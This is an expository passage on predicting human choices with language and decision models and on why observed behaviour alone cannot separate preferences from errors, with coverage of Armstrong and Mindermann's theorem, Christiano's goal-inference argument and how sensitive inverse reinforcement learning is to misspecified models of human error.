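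Many researchers skip the fitting and ask a language model what people would do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, using 9,831 problems from choices13k. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would choose, its answers correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always takes the gamble with the higher average payout, while people's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's choices at 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed the rule less closely, but the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, predicted people's choices no better and sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

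Liu and colleagues treat the average-payout rule as the rational one, although someone who dislikes risk can break it without making a mistake. Their second experiment avoids this problem by asking for inferences about other people's tastes. Across 47 examples of a person choosing one set of objects over others, GPT-4o's inferences about what the person liked had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. People, too, interpret others' choices as more rational than they are. A chatbot that infers a shopper's preferences may therefore agree with human judges and still treat the shopper's mistakes as preferences.

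These models are now old, but the problem has grown in newer ones. In a 2026 study of Psych-201, Binz and colleagues compared base models, which only continue text, with versions that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants. Post-training made the models worse at predicting human responses in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to handle images. These effects are small, but among Alibaba's Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. The base models improved over the same period.

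Models' top guesses matched people's responses less often after they were trained as assistants, so less varied answers alone do not explain their worse fit. Adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, barely changed the fit to individual responses (by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). Centaur, which was trained on human choices, predicted responses in new tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model.

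Assistants show human-like biases, but sometimes for the wrong reasons. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, they also told the models that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and gave other examples of people choosing the larger amount. Anyone indifferent between the currencies would make the same choices, so the examples are not evidence that people prefer Tenits. Yet both models then favoured payment in Tenits, and GPT-4o concluded every time that people prefer them.

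Another of their studies measured loss aversion, or how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. GPT-4o's loss aversion was 1.09 when it had nothing to read. It was 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion in people, even though the paper describes loss aversion as a bias, and 1.04 after a paper reporting almost none. Qwen's figures moved in the same direction but much less, between 1.05 and 1.17. The prompt had told the models to answer using only the text provided, so some of the change may come from following that instruction. The result still undermines the use of chatbots as evidence about people, because a chatbot's loss aversion can depend on which paper it processed last. In a related test with invented results, a claimed sample of 43 people influenced the models about as much as one of 10,583.

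### Matching the spread of human answers

Simulated people can be far too alike even when their average answers look right. Two studies from November 2026 address this problem. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten decision models with eight language models in three settings. Decision models are a new type of AI model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text.

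The first setting was a survey that asked American households how a 10% rise or fall in future earnings would change their spending, with seven possible answers. In a test using details of 1,000 real respondents, the four leading decision models all came closer to the human distribution of answers than any language model did. Most language models did worse than a baseline that gave every answer the same probability. In the second setting, a set of classic economic games, the leading decision models again came closer to the human distribution, but language models were better at predicting the most common answer.

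In the third setting, which involved real stakes, applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one, at wages that varied from person to person. The share who chose the flexible job changed gradually with the wage gap. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual change fairly well, while language models tended to switch from one job to the other all at once.

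However, between 25% and 30% of the applicants seem to have chosen at random, judging by how many took the less flexible job even when it paid $5 an hour less. Nearly all the models had estimated rates of random choice below 10%, and most were near zero. Saxena and colleagues removed the random choices before comparing the curves, so a good match means that a model resembles attentive applicants. They also warn that the published results were probably in the models' training data.

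In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron to reproduce the spread of people's answers. Since few experimenters publish individual responses, they created virtual respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and treatment effects, and trained Chiron on those. The data covered 78 social science experiments, and they held out 15 of these for testing.

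The spread of answers matters because psychologists usually report an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If a new wording moves people's average answer by half a point and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect size is 0.33. If simulated respondents move by the same half point but their answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect size is 2. General language models made this kind of error, missing the human effect size by 1.25 to 3.90 on average. Chiron missed by 0.22 and got the direction right in 38 of 42 cases. An error of 0.22 could still hide a small bias or double it.

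Chiron also predicted individuals more accurately, at 50.4% across 29 domains compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading language models. Most of these domains are questionnaires, so the result is better evidence of how well Chiron predicts people's answers than of how well it predicts choices with consequences. The virtual respondents were matched to published averages and standard deviations, which do not reveal which real person gave which answers, so the model cannot learn from them whether people who show one bias also show another.

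### Does a good prediction explain anything?

Several cognitive scientists object that a model like Centaur would explain nothing even if it predicted behaviour perfectly. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, and that mechanisms rule some behaviour out. For example, no serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur's design would fit such data as readily as real data, so its success with human data does not explain why people behave as they do. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's moves with only 35%. This does not answer the objection, because it shows what Centaur learned from human data and not what the same design could have learned from other data.

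Orr and colleagues go further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), arguing that Centaur's breadth across the 160 experiments is weak evidence that it has captured the different processes people use. People in those experiments remember lists, learn categories and weigh gambles, while Centaur performs the same task every time, which is to continue a story about someone in an experiment.

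Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task but no training on human choices. For some of these models, the difference in fit from Centaur was not statistically significant. If a model with no such training fits about as well, a good fit on that task can't show that Centaur has acquired human-like mechanisms.

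A black-box model can still help people find an explanation. Binz and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to describe participants' strategy in an experiment where they chose between two products, each with four expert ratings. According to its description, people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this rule fitted worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies gave a one-line formula that scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. Peterson and colleagues had arrived at their mixture of theories in much the same way.

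CORE allows a more direct answer, because its designers chose its mechanisms in advance and can remove them to see which effects depend on them. It reproduced only 22 of the 67 effects without its layers, and 42 without forgetting. Some of its internal quantities also behave as theories of learning predict. In experiments made up of separate games, the learning rate in one part of the memory fell as a game went on in 15 of 17 cases, as expected for a learner growing more certain. Binz and Schulz picked that part because it showed the pattern most strongly, but learning rates fell on average in 89 of the 128 parts of that layer.

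The reply is only partly convincing. Binz and Schulz concede that CORE's "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not", because the model learns from data how to set its keys, learning rates and forgetting, and no theory predicts what the settings should be. The component that matters most, stacking several layers, is also standard in networks unrelated to psychology. CORE does contain mechanisms, which answers the complaint that large predictive models have none. But these mechanisms concern how people store and retrieve information, and none of them represents what people want. The only reward function one could derive from its button probabilities is the log-probability reward, which treats every habit and slip as a preference.

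### Which choices were mistakes?

None of these models identifies which choices were errors. Centaur's training rewards predicting a careless key press as much as predicting a considered decision. CORE outputs a probability for each button, and a decision model outputs one for each option. If CORE had reproduced the decoy effect, it would have output one set of probabilities for the menu with the inferior product and another for the menu without it, but its output would not show which set reflects what shoppers want.

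The mixture of theories comes closest, because it contains utility curves that someone could read as preferences. But it contains two, and they can imply different choices. Take a coin flip that wins $6 or loses $5. If gains and losses count equally, the flip is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = $0.50, so accepting is better. If losses count one and a half times as much, it is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 7.5 = −$0.75, so refusing is better. An economist who regards loss aversion as a mistake would advise people to take the bet, while one who regards it as a preference would advise them to refuse. Both could use the same fitted model and get the same score on every held-out choice. Peterson and colleagues call their theory descriptive and leave it to human ingenuity to turn it into a normative one.

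## Can observation alone separate preferences from errors?

Two different people could produce the choices in the original pair of gambles. The first cares only about money but misjudges likely gains, treating an 80% chance as if it were about 53%. The second judges every probability correctly but also values certainty, and would count knowing the outcome in advance as worth an extra $12. The table shows each option's dollar value to each person and how often each person takes the $30 option.

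| | Misjudges the 80% chance | Values certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $30 | 30 | 30 + 12 = 42 |
| 80% chance of $45 | 24 | 36 |
| 25% chance of $30 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 20% chance of $45 | 9 | 9 |
| Takes $30, first problem | 78% | 78% |
| Takes $30, second problem | 42% | 42% |

For both people, the $30 option leads by $6 in the first problem and trails by $1.50 in the second. Softmax choice with β = 0.21 therefore predicts the same choice probabilities for both, which match the shares Tversky and Kahneman observed. More of the same choices would not distinguish the two people, but they need different help. A program acting for the first person should take the 80% gamble, which is worth $6 more on average than the sure $30. If it did the same for the second person, that person would lose $6 of value.

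Economists often settle such questions by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It rules out the first person in the gambles example before anyone has looked at the data.

### Every reward function fits some choice model

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann turn this problem into a general result. They give the observer every advantage. The observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy π, so watching for longer would add nothing. The remaining task is to split the policy into a reward function R and a choice model p. Such a pair, called a decomposition, fits if

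p(R) = π

For simplicity, the person takes one definite action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The first theorem is that every reward function, paired with some choice model p, can produce the observed policy π. The proof uses a p that returns π for every reward function.

A small example shows how little the observer learns. Suppose a person chooses between A and B, and the reward function ranks A higher, B higher or both equally. A choice model assigns an action to each of these three reward functions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 choice models and 24 pairs of a reward function and a choice model. Seeing the person pick A eliminates 12 pairs but leaves four for each reward function. An observer who initially considered all 24 pairs equally likely therefore still considers the three reward functions equally likely.

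Watching people in a second environment can remove the ambiguity that comes from reward shaping, but it doesn't help separate preferences from errors. The second environment only adds states to the policy, and a choice model that ignores rewards can fit people's choices in those states too.

Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the program's policy earns. In a single choice with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest regret is 2, which comes from taking an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A program that always picks A risks a regret of 2 if the person wanted B. Flipping a coin limits the expected regret to 1 whatever the person wanted, and no policy guarantees less.

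Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a program follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. The person's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is consistent with the behaviour under some choice model. A reviewer of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* objected that this part was not new and advised putting more weight on the argument about simplicity.

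*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* proves a related bound for a 2026 model of passive archives of any length. Suppose two possible worlds produce records with the same distribution but require different actions. Any procedure that relies only on the records will recommend any given action equally often in both worlds. If it is right 70% of the time in one, it is right at most 30% of the time in the other. Whatever the procedure, its error rate is at least one half in at least one of the worlds. The two gamblers are such a pair as long as the records contain only these four options.

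### A smaller amount of freedom is enough

Researchers don't usually allow the choice model to be anything at all, but much less freedom can cause the same trouble. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots, where a person sees two answers and picks the better one. In Xing's model, the log-odds of picking answer A over answer B are

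η + β × (v_A − v_B)

Here v is the value the person would give an answer after careful thought, and β ≥ 0 is how much attention the person pays to the difference in v between answers. The term η is a default pull towards one answer, perhaps because it is longer or comes first.

If 60% of people pick A, the log-odds are 0.41. This could mean that A is better by 0.41 points, with β = 1 and no default pull, or that B is better by 1 point, with β = 0.5 and a pull of 0.91 towards A, since 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. A larger neural network or more comparisons would not help distinguish these explanations, because they all have the same likelihood.

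Setting every default to zero recovers part of the answer, because the majority must then favour the better option. But the comparisons give no reason to do so.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reaches a more negative result for biases that depend on what a person already believes, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing views. In its model, an estimator given only the person's actions does no better than chance.

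### The degenerate decompositions

The choice model in the proof of the first theorem is obviously silly, and an observer might hope to exclude it and a few others like it by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such decompositions, which they call degenerate, and another that reverses the sign of the reward.

A person can either eat crisps or leave them. The person eats them when an open bag is on the table, but not when the crisps are in a cupboard upstairs. A sensible reading is that the person would rather not eat crisps but cannot resist them when they are within reach. The table lists the rewards for eating and leaving, in that order.

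| Decomposition | Choice model | Bag on the table | Bag in the cupboard | A program maximising this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Eats what is within reach; otherwise takes the best action | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Never serves crisps |
| Indifferent | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Does anything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Copies the person |
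| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Does the opposite of the person |
| Sign-flipped | Eats what is within reach; otherwise takes the worst action | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Always serves crisps |

Every row predicts the same behaviour. In the last row, leaving the crisps is the worst thing the person can do, and the person does it upstairs because the choice model picks the worst action whenever nothing is within reach. This row is the sensible one with a minus sign added to the reward function and another inside the choice model, so the two cancel. The same change can be made to any decomposition into a reward function and a choice model without altering the behaviour it predicts.

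The person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy decompositions, but under the anti-greedy one every action is a mistake that loses 1 point. The reward in the greedy row is close to the log-probability reward.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several explanations for the same data, and usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a decomposition by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument then goes as follows:

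1. Take the simplest decomposition that fits. Applying its choice model to its reward function gives the policy, so a short addition turns a program for the decomposition into a program for the policy.
2. Another short addition turns a program for the policy into a program for any of the three degenerate decompositions. The indifferent one needs only an instruction to return this policy and a reward of zero everywhere.
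3. Each degenerate decomposition is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.
4. The sign-flipped twin of any decomposition is also at most slightly longer, because it needs only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove all four steps, given an assumption about the programming language, which they need because a program's length depends on the language. A language could, for example, represent the sensible decomposition with the single character 0 and require millions of characters for every other one. They therefore assume a language in which each conversion adds at most c bits, where c is small enough to seem reasonable. Ordinary languages should qualify, since the greedy choice model needs little more than a loop that finds the largest number in a list. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

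A slight difference in length can still matter a great deal, because the standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. An explanation that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. If the sensible decomposition were the shortest, this prior could heavily favour it over the three degenerate ones. So the four steps alone don't show that searching for simple explanations would go wrong.

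The sign of the reward function is harder to infer. "Minimise the cost" is about as easy to program as "maximise the reward", and which takes fewer bits depends on the programming language. A simplicity prior may assign a higher probability to a reward function than to its negative, but for reasons that have nothing to do with the person.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't help. The indifferent decomposition runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy decomposition looks slower because it has to run the policy once for every available action to find the best one. But it and the third decomposition can run almost as fast as the policy if the choice model can read the reward function's source code, find the policy inside, and run it once.

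Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the choice model doesn't work either. The indifferent decomposition has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy one has a very simple choice model. Requiring the reward function and choice model to be about equally complex would exclude all three decompositions, but it would admit hybrids that are indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest.

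### The part that is a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity favors the wrong decompositions. This conclusion also requires the sensible decomposition to be much more complex than the simplest one, which they conjecture and support with informal arguments.

A sensible decomposition of choices into preferences and errors contains a great deal of information about the errors. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account has to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

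The second is that judgements about rationality vary, so the policy can't determine them by itself. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle closely related to the pair of gambles, and they disagreed about which choices were rational. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. A decomposition that matches one group's judgements therefore contains information about whose judgements it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

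The earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* went further and derived a theorem by assuming that facts about a person's errors take many extra bits to write down, even for someone who knows the person's whole policy. The reviewer called this a strong assumption that the draft did not justify, but found the authors' later explanation convincing and raised the score.

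### Would the same argument defeat physics?

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that the same argument would make simplicity a useless guide to the laws of nature, a conclusion few physicists would accept. Physicists also split what they observe into two parts, the laws and the initial conditions. The same observations would fit an empty starting point with a law that lists everything that ever happens, or a starting point that contains the whole list with laws that do nothing. Both accounts are at most slightly longer than the shortest correct one, because each can replace the list with that shortest account, which generates it.

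The reply also challenges the conjecture. The sensible decomposition may be extremely complex, but so is a human policy, and the decomposition may still be the shortest way to write that policy down. If the brain does pursue something like a reward function using something like a flawed planner, the shortest program for the policy might contain both. In that case, a degenerate decomposition would have to contain them too, plus a little extra, so the sensible one would be simpler.

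Defenders of the result have given two main answers. One is that physicists and helpers have different goals. Physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen under other conditions. A person's complete policy already gives these predictions about the person, since it covers every situation. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to do after learning the policy, while someone trying to help would still have to work out what the person wants.

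This answer only partly succeeds, because physicists also need the right split between laws and starting conditions to reason about events that never happened. Under a law that lists everything that happens, changing the starting conditions changes nothing, which would imply that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have had no effect.

The other answer is that the sensible decomposition contains facts about error that the policy lacks. A program that produces both the policy and those facts should be longer than one that produces only the policy, just as a compressed file with two pictures is usually larger than a file with one. But if the shortest program for the policy already works through a planner and a reward function, the facts about error add almost nothing to its length. Nobody has found a simple way to derive those facts from behaviour, which is some evidence for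 the conjecture, though nobody has found the shortest program for a human policy either.

The reply therefore seems right that the boldest claim, that a search for simple explanations would settle on a degenerate decomposition, remains unproved. But it doesn't show that observation can determine the sign of the reward. Physical theories also have sign-flipped versions that make the same predictions, and a physicist can use either. A sign-flipped model of a person also predicts the same behaviour, but a program that uses it to help will do the reverse of what the person wants. The first theorem also still holds, because it makes no claim about simplicity. Without some assumption about how people choose, their behaviour places no limit on the reward function.

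### A perfect forecast with no model of mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without proving a theorem. In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and very hard even when the person is making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

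Researchers normally prefer the model that predicts more accurately, and that standard works well for copying an expert. But to do better than a tired radiologist, a program needs a model of mistakes to determine which parts of the radiologist's behaviour to keep and which to discard. Predictive accuracy can't identify the right model of mistakes, because every row in the table about crisps predicts equally well.

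Most existing models of mistakes are simple, such as softmax choice. Christiano doubts that a realistic one would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. It is also unclear whether people are imperfectly pursuing any fixed goal that such a model could recover. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, but that is not what researchers hope to learn.

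Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains where people come close to getting what they want. Driving to a destination is one such domain, but designing a city or running a company is not. The Google Maps result is consistent with this, since a fitted reward function can improve route suggestions without explaining every wrong turn.

A program might also avoid having to model people's mistakes by giving them more information and more time, then learning from what they decide. This requires less knowledge of psychology, but it assumes that people's slower judgements are closer to what they want, which is itself an assumption about when people make mistakes.

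### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to make such assumptions already. They constantly infer what others want, and their conclusions often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to programs, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone.

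Their example is a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, kings over tens. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold, the two remaining tens, would beat her. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which leads to a comparison of hands.

If Alice wants money, she calls because she has looked at the cards and expects to win. But she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In that case, she calls because she has judged from his confidence that he has the tens, and she expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice's action is the same under both, and it is rational given her estimate in each case.

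The difference would show up in the procedure Alice follows, which Armstrong and Mindermann write out as two short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. An observer who could read the program would know what Alice wants if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents it. The normative assumption that it does is easy to accept for a program with clear labels, but a brain has no labels, so someone would have to work out which activity represents an estimate and which represents a goal.

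One could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. If she called with the better hand, most people would infer that she wanted money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this inference already relies on many assumptions about how people behave. A choice model that reverses her goals whenever she can see Bob's cards would fit the call just as well.

How much information such assumptions must contain is an open question. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a 2026 analysis, shows how the choice of assumption affects what an observer can infer about a person who is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can infer at most the preferred action in each state. If the observer assumes softmax choice, the observer can bound the error in the whole reward function, depending on how often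 the person visits each state. But the softmax assumption is stronger, and it is false for people with systematic biases.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples are enough. Researchers might tell a program that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. The program could then interpret psychology papers, novels and people's own accounts of their regrets. Without that information, these texts are only more behaviour to predict. A program could treat a person's stated regret over a bag of crisps as words chosen for their effect, like a dishonest politician's speech.

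In Armstrong's pessimistic case, biases and preferences have too much in common for a few labels to generalise, so the program learns the examples it was given but makes large errors on new ones. Anchoring may well cause this problem, because a person who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number behaves, formally, much like someone whose taste for chocolate depends on the circumstances.

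## How wrong is the learned reward when the model of human error is wrong?

The learned reward can be exactly right or have the wrong sign, depending on which part of the choice model is wrong. Some part will always be wrong, because a fully correct model would need a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour. As Skalse and Abate point out, such an account would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Researchers therefore need to know which mistakes in the choice model distort the learned reward.

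### Actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer can easily be wrong about what a person could have done, what they knew, or what they were planning.

An observer who wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action may conclude that the person strongly dislikes it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shop that sells two packets of peanuts. The shopper notices only the more expensive one, which has flashy packaging and fewer peanuts, and buys it. Under softmax choice, someone with a single option takes it with probability 1 whatever its reward, so the purchase gives no evidence about the shopper's tastes. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

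The error in the learned reward depends on how the options a person considered overlap with the options the robot assumes they considered. Suppose three packets are worth 1, 2 and 3 points to a shopper, who notices only the two worst and buys the 2-point packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw all three will correctly infer that the 2-point packet is better than the 1-point packet, but wrongly infer that it is also better than the 3-point packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw only the two best will make only the wrong inference.

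Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing a robot routes across a grid containing lava. They tested five kinds of overlap between the set of routes the person chose from and the set the robot assumed. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its route. The worst losses came when the person had overlooked the best route and each set contained routes missing from the other. These were about ten times the worst losses in the two most similar cases. If the person would pick the same route from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average loss is zero when both mistakes are equally likely.

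An observer can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a program that watches someone repeatedly forget their passwords may infer that they mean to keep resetting them.

Long-term plans are hard to detect in data because records often end before a plan pays off. A website may log a student reading course notes but not the exam or the internship that follows. Even a complete record can mislead an observer who has the wrong model of planning. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for doing the work, and finishing brings a reward that the observer has to infer. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would do the work on the first day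 or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's choices. The first allowed only for softmax noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her valuing finishing less than she disliked the work. When she finished on day nine, its estimate returned roughly to its starting point, because the model now attributed her whole record to noise. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing. If k = 1 per day, a point of tedium tomorrow counts as half a point today, so putting the work off looks attractive every day until the last, even if finishing matters a great deal to her.

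Choosing the model that predicts best may not help. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a small error about the plan could push it below 99%. The simpler model would then be more accurate, but if a shortcut to the goal appeared, it would wrongly predict more boring days. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect the way the person does the task to reveal the goal, but they note that linguists expected models based on sentence structure to predict text best, and simpler models did better.

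### What common choice models tolerate

Write f for the choice model that the researcher assumes and g for the one that the person actually follows. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the person's true reward function is R*, the researcher observes the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R such that f(R) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, say that f is robust to g, with error at most ε, if four conditions hold:

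1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. The assumed model f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. The two models are different.

The first condition limits the error that misspecification can cause. The second requires the method to work when the model is correct, and the third ensures that the researcher never sees behaviour that the model rules out.

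The distance between two reward functions runs from 0 to 1. It is half the straight-line distance between them after removing shaping terms and other changes that don't affect decisions, and rescaling both to length 1. Reward functions at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and those at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions, meaning those at right angles to each other, are about 0.7 apart.

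The table shows what happens when a researcher assumes softmax choice.

| What the researcher gets wrong | What softmax still guarantees |
|---|---|
| The value of β | The correct ranking of all policies |
| The form of the noise, if people take every action sometimes and a best action most often | The correct best policies, but perhaps not the ranking of the others |
| The discount factor, by any amount | No error limit below 0.5 |
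| The probabilities of what happens next, by any amount | No error limit below 0.5 |
| The person's choice probabilities, by any amount | No error limit below 1 |

The first two rows come from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). A wrong β is harmless because doubling β and halving every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The second row covers someone who makes more mistakes when tired, as long as they still pick the best action most often in each state. It doesn't cover someone who usually gives in to a doughnut when the café would be better, so assuming softmax for that person can produce a reward whose best policy is wrong.

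Other choice models tolerate less error. If the learned reward has to rank policies correctly, the maximum entropy model tolerates any error in the weight on entropy but no other mistake. The model of perfectly rational choice tolerates no mistakes.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can make a program act against a person's preference. For example, someone with a discount factor of 0.90 might choose between 100 points now and 112 points one step later. The later reward is worth 0.90 × 112 = 100.8 to them, so with β = 1 they choose it 69% of the time. A researcher who knows that the immediate reward is 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will infer that the later reward is 100.8 / 0.91 = 110.8. If a program then uses this inferred reward with the correct discount factor, it values the later option at 99.7 and takes the 100 points. An even smaller error can have the same effect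 if the two options are closer in value to the person.

Small errors about probabilities have a similar effect when an action can lead to large gains or losses. If an action wins or loses 1,000 points with equal probability, its average payoff is zero. A researcher who thinks the chance of winning is 51% will calculate an average of 20 points.

The last row of the table reflects how nearly identical behaviour can come from opposite preferences. Someone who picks an option 50.1% of the time slightly prefers it, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time slightly prefers the alternative, but any real dataset contains enough sampling error to confuse the two.

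These are worst cases, proved mathematically without data from real or simulated people. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward function. The later proof shows that this isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show how often the lack of a guarantee matters. Ruling out some reward functions in advance might remove the bad cases, as Skalse and Abate note, provided the true reward function isn't excluded.

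### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, partly because they assume more. They measure error in the choice model by the KL divergence between the person's policy π* and the assumed policy π̃, and error in the reward by the squared distance between its true parameters θ* and the fitted parameters θ̃.

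The first result is that even a very small error in the choice model can make the learned reward badly wrong when actions are continuous, such as the position of a dial. Given any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the reward learned from that person's actions has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

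For example, suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether low or high settings bring more reward. The researcher sees one setting, 0.9, and infers that θ is close to 1. But if θ is below 0.001, this person is a billion times more likely than the researcher's model assumes to choose a setting in a tiny window around 0.9. The window is so narrow that they still almost never choose a setting in it, and their policy barely differs from the assumed one. A researcher who knew about this quirk would treat the observed setting as strong evidence that θ is below 0.001.

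The quirk has to sit exactly where the researcher happens to look, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Their second result rules out such cases by requiring the log-probability of every action to be a smooth dome as a function of θ, with a curvature of at least c. This condition is called strong log-concavity. It means, for example, that raising the reward for chocolate can't make someone less likely to choose vanilla and then more likely again. If it holds for both the real and the assumed policy, and only one reward function fits the data best, then on average

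E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2 / c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Halving the error in the choice model then halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. If c = 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the limit is 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2.

The limit's usefulness depends on c. For softmax choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. When choices are nearly even, this is about 0.25, so the multiplier 2 / c is about 8. If the reward gap might be large enough that people choose the better option 99% of the time, c can be no more than about 0.01, and the multiplier is at least 200.

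Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause:

KL ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃) × (1 − γ*))

With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is 8.9. A person who always takes the same action diverges by only 1.4 from a model that gives all four actions equal probability, so a limit of 8.9 is not very informative.

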